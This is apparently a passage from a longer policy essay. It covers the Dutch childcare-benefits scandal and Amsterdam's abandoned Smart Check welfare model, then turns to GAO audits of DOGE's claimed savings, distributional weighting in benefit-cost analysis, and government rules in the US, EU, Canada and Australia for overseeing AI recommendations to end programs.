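Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the tax administration wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The algorithm that many accounts put at the center of the scandal cannot explain every case. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the tax authority ordered Chermaine Leysner in 2012 to repay her childcare benefit going back to 2008. The office did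 not adopt its risk model until 2013.

### A benefit paid before anyone checked it

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96 percent for low-income households and 33.3 percent for high-income ones. The tax administration's benefits office pays in advance, calculates the final amount later and reclaims any overpayment.

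The office had to pay within eight weeks, usually before it could check anything. Politicians had chosen this design, which relied on trust and was open to abuse. In the "Bulgarian fraud", as it became known, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how the office used nationality, describes this background. Officials had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case led them to focus on it even more. The problem they faced was real, but it was organized crime rather than parents losing receipts.

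### The risk classification model

The model scored applications and renewals on how likely they were to be inaccurate. Its developers compared past applications that the office had classified as correct or incorrect, and the model could adjust itself as it processed more. It used several dozen weighted risk factors, and an application's score was the total of the points it got for each factor it met. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review and suspended payments to the parents.

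One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept when non-citizens got higher scores for it. Citizenship had some relevance, since non-citizens can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the office needed to know whether applicants were lawful residents, and citizenship was a poor proxy for that. The data protection authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information.

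The official who reviewed an application was not told why it had scored so highly. Even Lavingia's script for the veterans' contracts gave a reason for each verdict, which a reviewer could reject. A Dutch official knew only that something was probably wrong, and may well have kept looking until they found an error. The tax office maintained that the model screened for inaccuracy rather than fraud, but the official could label a parent a fraudster over an error of any size.

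Officials also selected people without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The alert had involved at most 2.5 percent of them.

### What a €200 shortfall cost

Parents had to pay part of the day-care bill themselves. If they paid late or not in full, or if a signature was missing from the contract with the day-care center, the office could reclaim everything it had paid them.

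In a simplified example, a low-income couple's day care costs €12,500 for the year, and the government reimburses 96 percent.

€12,500 × 0.96 = €12,000 in benefit

€12,500 − €12,000 = €500 for the parents to pay

The parents pay only €300 of their €500, so the day-care center receives €12,300. If the office reduced the benefit in proportion, the parents would owe very little.

€12,300 × 0.96 = €11,808 in benefit

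€12,000 − €11,808 = €192 to repay

Under the all-or-nothing reading, the couple had no right to any benefit that year and owed the full €12,000, more than 60 times as much. If they had made the same mistake three years in a row, they would have owed €36,000. A high-income family with the same day-care bill would have received about €4,160, so it could have lost no more than that for the same €200, even though it could better afford to repay.

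If an official had labeled parents as fraudsters, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence when they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. That barred them from repaying in installments. The office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster, and did not check what the parents had intended. A family with several children in day care could exceed €10,000 just by claiming what it was entitled to.

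Parents who tried to clear themselves often could not find out what they had done wrong. The office asked for more evidence but refused to say which documents were missing.

### A fraud operation that had to cover its costs

The tax administration had to show that its new fraud detection methods were efficient by recovering enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for them. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. As with Michigan's penalty revenue, money collected from falsely accused people counted as much as money collected from actual fraudsters.

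The all-or-nothing reading made this incentive much stronger. Suppose investigating the couple in the example cost €1,000. Under a proportional rule, the office would reclaim €192, so it would lose money and have a good reason to leave such families alone. Under the all-or-nothing reading, it would reclaim €12,000, enough to cover that investigation and eleven more. Minor errors by poor families, which would otherwise have been the least worthwhile cases to pursue, became some of the most worthwhile.

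### The court's two readings of one statute

Under Dutch benefits law, a parent owes the whole difference when the office revises a benefit downward. The Council of State's judicial division, the highest court for such disputes, interpreted the law strictly. It held that parents who could not prove they had paid all their day-care costs had no right to any benefit, and that the office had to reclaim everything, regardless of the effect on the family.

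Parents' lawyers could appeal to the principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law, which forbids decisions whose harmful effects are out of proportion to their aims. But officials can weigh those effects only where the law leaves them a choice, and they had none as long as the court held that full recovery was mandatory.

On October 23, 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the office could set the benefit in proportion to what parents had actually paid, and had to consider their interests before deciding how much to reclaim. Parliament had not changed the provisions, but the court had seen how severe the consequences were and now read them as giving the office discretion rather than imposing a duty. In 2021, after reviewing its own rulings, the court admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

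The court was correcting its own interpretation, since the Dutch legislation never expressly provided that a €200 shortfall cancels a €12,000 benefit. Its earlier caution still had some merit. Judges who soften a statute because they dislike the results can end up doing the legislature's job, as two dissenters worried in Michigan's *Bauserman* case.

This case suggests that adding a legal check may not make AI recommendations safe. If someone had given a good model the statute and the case law in 2018 and asked whether the office had to reclaim the full €12,000, the model would have answered yes, which was correct under the law at the time. To catch the injustice, someone would have had to ask whether the result was proportionate, or whether the court might be wrong.

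The Dutch office left the benefit in place, but it and the court treated an optional step as a legal duty. Officials who believe that a harsh step is mandatory have little reason to look for a milder one. DOGE's tools could make the opposite mistake, ending a program by classing as optional something that Congress had required. A model that sorts rules into "required" and "not required" can make either mistake.

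The tax office went beyond what the law required. A government advisory committee concluded that it had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. That year Sandra Palmen, one of the tax office's legal advisers, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

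### Who was hit

The data protection authority found that the office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship in the risk model and used nationality to search for organized fraud. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the office still held records of more than 1.4 million people's second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. The article calls these records discriminatory, but the summary of the authority's report uses that word only for the risk model and the fraud searches.

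The tax administration had told the authority in July 2017 that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this was partly wrong and partly incomplete.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the effects of the tax office's methods by analyzing all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The tax office had also made parents prove their own innocence for years. According to the Institute's *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022), a general finding of unequal treatment shifts the burden of proof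 in individual complaints, so the tax office would have to prove that it had not discriminated against a parent.

The Institute also cites a Statistics Netherlands figure that almost half of the recognized victims were born abroad. This is weaker evidence than the analysis of applications, because many of the people the government recognized as victims later turned out not to be victims.

### The inquiries, the resignation and the fines

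A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. The report condemned how rigidly the office had applied the rules and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. It did not settle whether the policy had hit some groups harder than others. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and led the next cabinet.

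A second parliamentary committee examined fraud policy more broadly. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), published in February 2024, it concluded that all three branches of government had failed and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. The finding of failure seems fair, since all three branches had accepted the strict reading of the law.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for the unlawful use of personal data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax administration suspected of fraud, often wrongly (*Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Together, the two fines equal the minimum compensation for 215 parents.

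### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, at a cost of at least €570 million. The total cost is now billions of euros.

A flat payment was a sensible way to help people quickly, but the government also made it to many who did not qualify. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the Finance Ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 or more each, they received at least €600 million. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that the parents do not have to pay the money back, that senior officials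 and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that real victims waited longer as a result. The €30,000 payment was a crude way to save time on compensation, as the office's earlier €3,000 threshold had been for payment plans, but the payment at least erred in the parents' favor.

By September 2026 officials had finished nearly all the full case assessments and were settling claims for further damages, according to the government's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Palmen, whose advice the tax office had ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. She had to step in again that month to prevent further delay (ANP, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In October the cabinet proposed clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give parents (Enneking,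 *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

The cost to the state may still rise. In a ruling published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling in parliament on December 3 (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

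### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

While the national scandal was unfolding, Amsterdam tried to build a model without these faults. It began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

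Smart Check's design addressed many of the criticisms of the childcare model. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. City staff could see which information had produced a score. A high score did not stop anyone's payments. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register.

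Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral. Other information can stand in for nationality, and the city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in the caseworkers' decisions. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
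|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and unfair to Dutch applicants on the remaining one. The figures imply that city staff judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones to warrant investigation. When those rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation burdens the person investigated.

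The city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that did not warrant investigation. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

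The project manager wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. This objection was better than any based on the bias tests, because it would have applied even to a model that treated every group equally.

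Smart Check selected people, so its fairness measures do not apply directly to a list of grants or contracts. But Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors before replacing them, tested the model on real applications and abandoned it when the results were bad. DOGE does not appear to have done any of this before officials acted on its lists. Before anyone lost money, an agency could run a model on last year's grants, have specialists check the results against the statutes and find out how often the model was wrong.

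The Dutch are still arguing about whether to use such models. NL Times reported in May 2026 that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The same is true of human decisions, though. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

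## What a savings figure leaves out

Unlike Amsterdam, which judged Smart Check by whether it picked the right people, DOGE measured its own work in dollars and published a running total on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. As of July 7, 2026, the page listed $110.3 billion in claimed savings. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a GAO audit from that August, breaks this down into $61.0 billion from contracts, $49.2 billion from grants and $0.1 billion from leases. The total covers all cancellations, whether or not anyone used AI to choose them.

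### Contract ceilings and freed money

DOGE's stated formula for a contract was:

claimed saving = total potential value − amount already obligated

A contract's total potential value is a ceiling that includes optional extra years the agency may never use and orders it may never place. Counting the unspent part as savings is like saying that someone who has spent $600 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit saves $9,400 by cancelling the card.

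GAO counts money as saved when an agency takes it back from a contract ("deobligates" it) and can use it for something else. It treats a lower contract ceiling or an unused option only as potential cost avoidance. The agency avoids a cost only if it would otherwise have spent the money and does not buy the same work elsewhere.

The largest error GAO describes involved a contract for computer support at more than 700 military hospitals and clinics. According to Defense News, DOGE listed it at about $1.83 billion, with $62 million obligated, and claimed $1.76 billion in savings. The formula gives roughly that figure. But after Defense Health Agency officials explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone. Nobody terminated it, reduced it or took any money back, and the claim was still on the page more than a year later.

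This was one of 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that GAO examined closely. Others had different problems.

| Contract | DOGE's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force base networks | $4 billion | The Air Force cut the ceiling by $3.75 billion but can raise it again |
| Financial system for a defense security agency | $28 million | The Air Force cut the ceiling, then gave the same firm a new $27.4 million contract for the same work |
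| Public health reporting registry | $14.7 million | The contract ran to its end with $141,489 left over |
| COVID-19 testing support | None | HHS took back about $50 million |

Agencies took back $77.8 million from the 21 contracts. DOGE had claimed more than $5.7 billion in savings on two of them, but most of the money taken back came from the COVID-19 contract, on which it had claimed nothing. GAO mainly picked contracts with very large claims, plus a few with none, so the sample doesn't represent the whole list. But claims this far off, like the made-up $34 million values from the VA's tool, could easily lead officials to look for savings in the wrong place.

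Across the whole list, GAO found 2,503 contracts, with $27.4 billion in claimed savings, for which federal procurement data showed no termination. The true figure may be slightly lower, because officials never updated the records of several thousand contracts at the US Agency for International Development. DOGE's formula accounted for only 27.5 percent of the claimed contract savings. For grants, GAO could not verify the method behind 96 percent of the claimed amount, and DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

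DOGE listed $113 million in savings from ending leases, but the leases on its list added up to only $53.5 million. The General Services Administration, the government's landlord, had already been ending 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed. GAO put the savings at $31.8 million, before subtracting moving costs and termination fees. In one case, the government decided to stay after all, but the building's owner refused to restore the old lease, and the new one cost over $1.5 million more per year.

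GAO did not calculate a corrected total. Some of the savings were surely real, and an agency that would have spent up to a contract's ceiling avoids a cost by lowering that ceiling. But DOGE added these possible future savings to money already freed and reported the total as savings.

### Replacement contracts and the deficit

A month later, GAO found an even larger gap at the Department of Homeland Security, which had reported that its 2025 contract terminations could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* identifies 438 contracts that the department ended fully or in part. By March 2026, the department had taken back $249 million from these contracts but committed another $157 million for settlements and continuing work, leaving a net $92 million.

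The $92 million and the $10.5 billion measure different things, since the larger figure includes spending that might have occurred as late as 2034. But nearly $10 billion of the larger figure came from 30 contracts for computer services and equipment, and the department still needed computers. When it ended those contracts, it said it could buy through government-wide ones instead, and it spent over $1.7 billion that way in fiscal year 2025. Buying through shared contracts may well be cheaper, but the saving would then be the difference in price, which nobody has calculated.

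In ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026), a lawyer asks Nate Cavanaugh, one of the DOGE officials who cancelled the humanities grants, whether he regrets that people might have lost important income. Cavanaugh, who is under oath, says no, because it was more important to bring the federal deficit down from $2 trillion to almost nothing. When asked whether DOGE reduced the deficit, he says it did not.

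The humanities grants could never have made much difference to the deficit. They totaled a little over $100 million, or about 0.005 percent of $2 trillion. Even if every dollar of savings listed on the Wall of Receipts had been real, the total would have equaled about 5.5 percent of one year's deficit, and many of the contracts ran for several years. Small savings still have value, but the deficit is a poor reason not to ask what a particular grant was worth.

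### Costs that move and benefits that disappear

An agency could answer all of GAO's objections and prove that ending a program had saved it $10 million. That figure would be correct for the agency's own budget, but someone else might be paying part of the cost. If a rural clinic closes, some of its patients will go to a hospital emergency room, and the hospital, the state or another federal program will pay. The same government can also face costs years later, as Australia's did with Robodebt, which ended up costing more than A$1 billion.

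A savings figure can also leave out lost tax revenue. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023), guidance from the President's budget office on analyzing spending programs, gives the example of a project that raises people's wages by $100. If they pay 20 percent in tax, they gain $80, and the other $20 reduces the project's cost to the government. If the project ends, the government loses that $20, so it saves less than it appears to unless the workers soon find other jobs.

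Savings figures can also understate the benefit of a cut. Taxes discourage some useful work and investment, and OMB estimated that this costs society about 25 cents for every dollar raised. By that estimate, a genuine saving of $10 million is worth $12.5 million to the public.

The biggest omission from a savings total is usually the benefit that people lose, and even a formal analysis can make that loss hard to see. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023), a left-leaning research group, points to a 2019 proposal to restrict food stamp eligibility, in which officials recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the federal government. In this kind of accounting, a dollar lost by a family and a dollar gained by the government cancel out. *Week in Regulation* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, makes a related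 complaint about a homeland security rule. The rule substantially changed transfer payments, but the department described its costs mostly in words.

Canceling a dollar lost by a recipient against a dollar saved by a taxpayer makes sense if the only question is whether the country as a whole has become richer or poorer. But a dollar for groceries probably matters more to a poor family than a dollar of lower taxes does to a comfortable one, and some economists want the analysis to reflect that.

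### Weighting benefits by income

They do it with a distributional weight, a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person:

weight = (median income ÷ recipient's income)^e

The ratio is raised to the power *e*, which describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone on the median income always has a weight of 1. If *e* is 0, everyone else does too, and the result is an ordinary analysis. If *e* is 1.4, a 1 percent rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by about 1.4 percent.

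Take an invented program that costs $10 million a year and gives benefits worth $8 million to people who live on a third of the median income. In an ordinary analysis it loses $2 million, and a model that had only those two numbers would reasonably recommend ending it. With *e* at 1.4:

3^1.4 ≈ 4.66

$8 million × 4.66 ≈ $37 million

The program's benefits are now almost four times its cost, assuming that the taxpayers who fund it earn the median income. If they earn twice that, each of their dollars counts as about 38 cents, and the ratio is even higher.

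The result depends on *e*, but less than one might expect.

| *e* | Weight | Benefits count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $8.0 million |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | $10.0 million |
| 0.6 | 1.93 | $15.5 million |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | $24.0 million |
| 1.4 | 4.66 | $37.2 million |

This program is justified at any value of *e* above about 0.2, so choosing between 1.0 and 1.4 would not change the result. The choice matters much more when recipients' incomes are close to the median. If they earned 80 percent of the median, the same $8 million would count as $10.9 million with *e* at 1.4 and $9.1 million with *e* at 0.6, and the program would be justified only at the higher value.

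OMB chose 1.4 as its default in 2023 after considering several kinds of evidence about how the value of money changes with income. One research review estimated 1.6, but OMB set that result aside because the review counted some estimates more than once. OMB did not explain how it combined the remaining evidence, so 1.4 is best seen as an informed judgment.

The formula appeared that November in both Circular A-94 and Circular A-4, the equivalent guidance for regulations. Agencies did not have to use it. In spending analyses, they could present the weighted result as their main estimate or alongside an unweighted one.

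The policy did not last long. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the executive order in which President Trump told OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) reports that OMB did this in February 2025. In April, OMB director Russell Vought replaced the new Circular A-94 with the 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). Neither the 2003 version of A-4 nor the 1992 version of A-94 includes the formula.

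### The dispute over weights

Supporters of distributional weights argue that ordinary benefit-cost analysis is already biased. Economists usually measure a benefit by how much people would pay for it, and poor people can't pay much. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call weights that correct for this "utility-weights". The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that these weights count everyone's welfare equally. Sunstein (2024), a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House's regulatory office, defended judging programs by their effect on welfare rather than by economic efficiency alone.

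Many specialists disagreed, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, who wrote to the White House to oppose the draft weights. One of the better arguments against the weights is that they can justify very wasteful programs. With a weight of 4.66, a $10 million program would pass if it gave poor people benefits worth only $2.2 million, even though they would be far better off with the $10 million in cash.

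This is a good reason for Congress to consider cash instead, but a much weaker reason for an agency to cancel the program. The agency usually has no power to hand out the money, so the recipients would lose their $2.2 million in benefits.

Critics also object to the formula's ethical assumptions. One is that a dollar is worth the same to everyone with the same income, although a disabled person may need far more money than a healthy one. Another is that society should maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, a view many voters don't share. Blomquist takes a more moderate position in *Advice on Guidance*. He would base the main estimate on ordinary market values but also show the effects on different groups, so that decision-makers can weigh both openly.

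That seems the most sensible approach for a list of possible cancellations. An agency could give the unweighted result, the weighted result and the value of *e* at which the conclusion changes. An official who still wanted to end the invented program would then have to defend treating a dollar as worth almost the same to rich and poor people. Analysts also need to avoid counting the same concern twice. For example, agencies already value a reduced risk of death equally for rich and poor people, and OMB warned that adding income weights to such values could exaggerate the effect.

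### Dignity, knowledge, preparedness and trust

Weights adjust benefits that already have a price, but some of the most important benefits of public programs don't have one. A ceiling lift lets a paralyzed veteran be moved without pain or embarrassment, and a scholarly edition of Roman laws may be useful to historians who haven't been born yet. An epidemic warning system appears to do nothing in most years. People are more likely to answer an agency's letters if they trust it to treat them honestly, and that trust is part of what Australia lost with Robodebt.

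These values are hard to price for different reasons. Nobody knows how likely the next epidemic is or who will eventually use a piece of research. Trust in government usually comes from many experiences, so it's difficult to say how much of it depends on one program. People may object to being asked how much money they would accept to give up their dignity, even if they understand the question.

The main argument for putting a price on such things anyway is that officials tend to treat anything without a price as worthless. Governments can't avoid trade-offs, and one that spends $5 million on a warning system instead of a clinic has implicitly compared their value. If the price is explicit, other people can at least criticize it and compare it with the prices used elsewhere.

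Agencies have put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death for decades. As of 2022, they typically used a "value of a statistical life" of $10 million to $12 million. According to OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), this measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk and does not put a price on any particular person. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, it saves two statistical lives a year. Many people find the term offensive, but without such a figure, safety programs would probably do worse against programs whose benefits are easy to sell.

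Others argue that a price misrepresents some values. If an analyst prices a veteran's dignity at $500, then saving $501 on office supplies would make up for losing it. Most people would reject that conclusion even at $5,000, because they object to trading dignity for savings. A price can also hide who made the decision. When an official says that a program isn't worth the burden it puts on patients, the public can argue with that official, but the same judgment expressed as a number in a spreadsheet looks like a finding.

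A 2011 executive order lets agencies consider and discuss values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", including human dignity (White House, 2023). The 2023 Circular A-4 went further and called for agencies to list all the important effects without a dollar figure in a table and briefly explain why each one matters, according to the National Law Review.

Break-even analysis offers a compromise. Instead of pricing the missing benefit, analysts work out how large it would have to be to change the verdict. OMB gives the example of a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and has $190 million in measured benefits. Pollution makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year. If the rule prevented all of this illness, it would break even at:

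$10 million ÷ 200,000 days = $50 per day

If it prevented only half, each day would have to be worth $100. Officials may not know exactly what a day without illness is worth, but most would probably agree that it is more than $50.

The method works especially well for preparedness. Suppose a warning system costs $5 million a year, and a serious epidemic would cost $10 billion. The system pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in 2,000, and experts can usefully argue about whether it does. DOGE claimed $6.5 million in savings on an HHS contract of this type, for tracking early reports of epidemics. GAO found that the department dropped some unfunded work but then added $4.5 million to pay for the rest, so it evidently still wanted the system.

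Break-even analysis is less helpful for dignity. It can show that a lift program would need to be worth another $100 per patient, but someone still has to make a moral judgment, not a technical one, about whether it is. So it makes sense to put a dollar value on preparedness where possible, use rough ranges for the value of knowledge, and leave dignity and most questions of trust to open debate, with the costs clearly stated.

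### Purposes that Congress has already chosen

Legislatures have already argued over whether many public programs are worth the money. When Congress told the humanities endowment to support the culture of minority and rural communities, it decided that the work was worth some public money without putting a price on that culture. Members who disagreed could vote against it. An analyst who leaves out this purpose because it has no price is evaluating a different program from the one Congress created.

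When the law requires a program, an agency that has doubts about it has to take them to Congress. But the requirement doesn't prove that the program's benefits exceed its costs. Legislators respond to lobbying, and they sometimes keep a requirement long after its purpose is gone, as with the Federal Reserve's report on $1 coins. A stated purpose also justifies a program as a whole, not every grant within it.

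In the meantime, the agency can look for a cheaper way to do what the law requires. Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis. It avoids most disputes about pricing because Congress has already set the goal, and the agency only has to compare the costs of different ways to reach it. The agency should also check whether the program reaches the people Congress wanted to help. If only a tenth of a program for poor families reaches them, that is strong evidence of waste, which the agency may be able to fix without new legislation.

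When the Department of Homeland Security reviewed more than 17,000 contracts in 2025, it took more account of the law than the VA's script did. GAO reports that the department classed a contract as "mission essential" if ending it would affect national security, critical functions or "statutory mandates". But because the category also covered contracts that mattered for reasons other than the law, the label alone did not show officials whether the department could legally stop the work.

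## Oversight of AI recommendations to end programs

Governments have written many rules for their own use of AI, but most were written for decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a benefit, visa or job. Those rules apply only indirectly, if at all, to a recommendation to end a program.

### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

Memorandum M-25-21 governs federal agencies' use of AI. OMB issued it on April 3, 2025, the last of the three days in which DOGE cancelled the humanities grants. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on certain interests, including human health and safety, and an individual's or entity's civil rights and access to government programs or critical government resources.

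A university or a clinic is an "entity," so a tool for choosing grants to cancel could count as high-impact even if no individual loses a benefit. The VA's script could count because some of the contracts it flagged affected patients' safety. A tool that lists regulations for repeal is harder to classify as high-impact, since repealing a rule often harms people only later, when someone else takes advantage of the repeal.

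OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding requests for benefits, detecting fraud and hiring federal employees. The list doesn't include choosing programs, grants, contracts or regulations to end. If officials decide that a listed use is not high-impact, they must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. These requirements don't apply to unlisted uses.

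The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies even more leeway. The government told McMahon that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step", and an agency could easily make the same argument here. OMB partly anticipates this, because a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. But although hiring is on the list, the federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency that used AI to help choose among grants could probably avoid the category too.

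For high-impact uses, the agency must test the tool and assess its effects compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train the staff who use the tool, monitor its performance and give affected individuals a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

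Testing the VA script before use would probably have exposed its made-up $34 million values. But even for high-impact AI, OMB doesn't require anyone to check whether a statute requires the item that the model recommends cutting. The impact assessment covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and lawfulness appears only in a general list of risks. The Biden administration's 2024 version of the policy required notifying people harmed by certain AI decisions, but OMB has since dropped that requirement. OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by humans, so it would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS.

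### Rules in Europe, Canada and Australia

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The act requires the people who oversee such a system to be able to override it and to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

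The act would have covered the Dutch childcare model. It probably would not cover a ministry that asked a model which benefit schemes to abolish, because this part of the act concerns individuals' eligibility. A family would therefore have more protection against losing its benefit by mistake than against the abolition of the whole scheme.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a similar limit. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An authority therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. But the regulation protects individuals and their personal data, so while it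 might help a historian whose own grant a model had cancelled, it wouldn't help a museum or its visitors.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions about a client, which can be a business, or help officials make them. The department must publish an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive could well cover a tool that recommends cancelling one company's grant, but it probably doesn't cover one that recommends closing a whole program, which is more of a policy decision. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government*, recommend impact assessments for American agencies too. They would improve on Canada's system by requiring agencies to take public comments, and respond to them, before any sensitive use.

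Australia's government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations in November 2023, and later consulted on a general framework for automated decisions. From December 10, 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organizations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions about individuals they make with computer programs that use personal information. The reform most relevant to ending programs is to require every budget proposal to state whether it needs legislation, regardless of whether the idea came from a minister, a consultant or an AI model.

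The Dutch national algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, covers more than decisions about individuals, so it could include a tool for finding programs to cut. But the government launched it without a general legal duty to register algorithms. Its entries also describe systems rather than their results, so a reader might learn that a ministry had such a tool but not which programs it had flagged.

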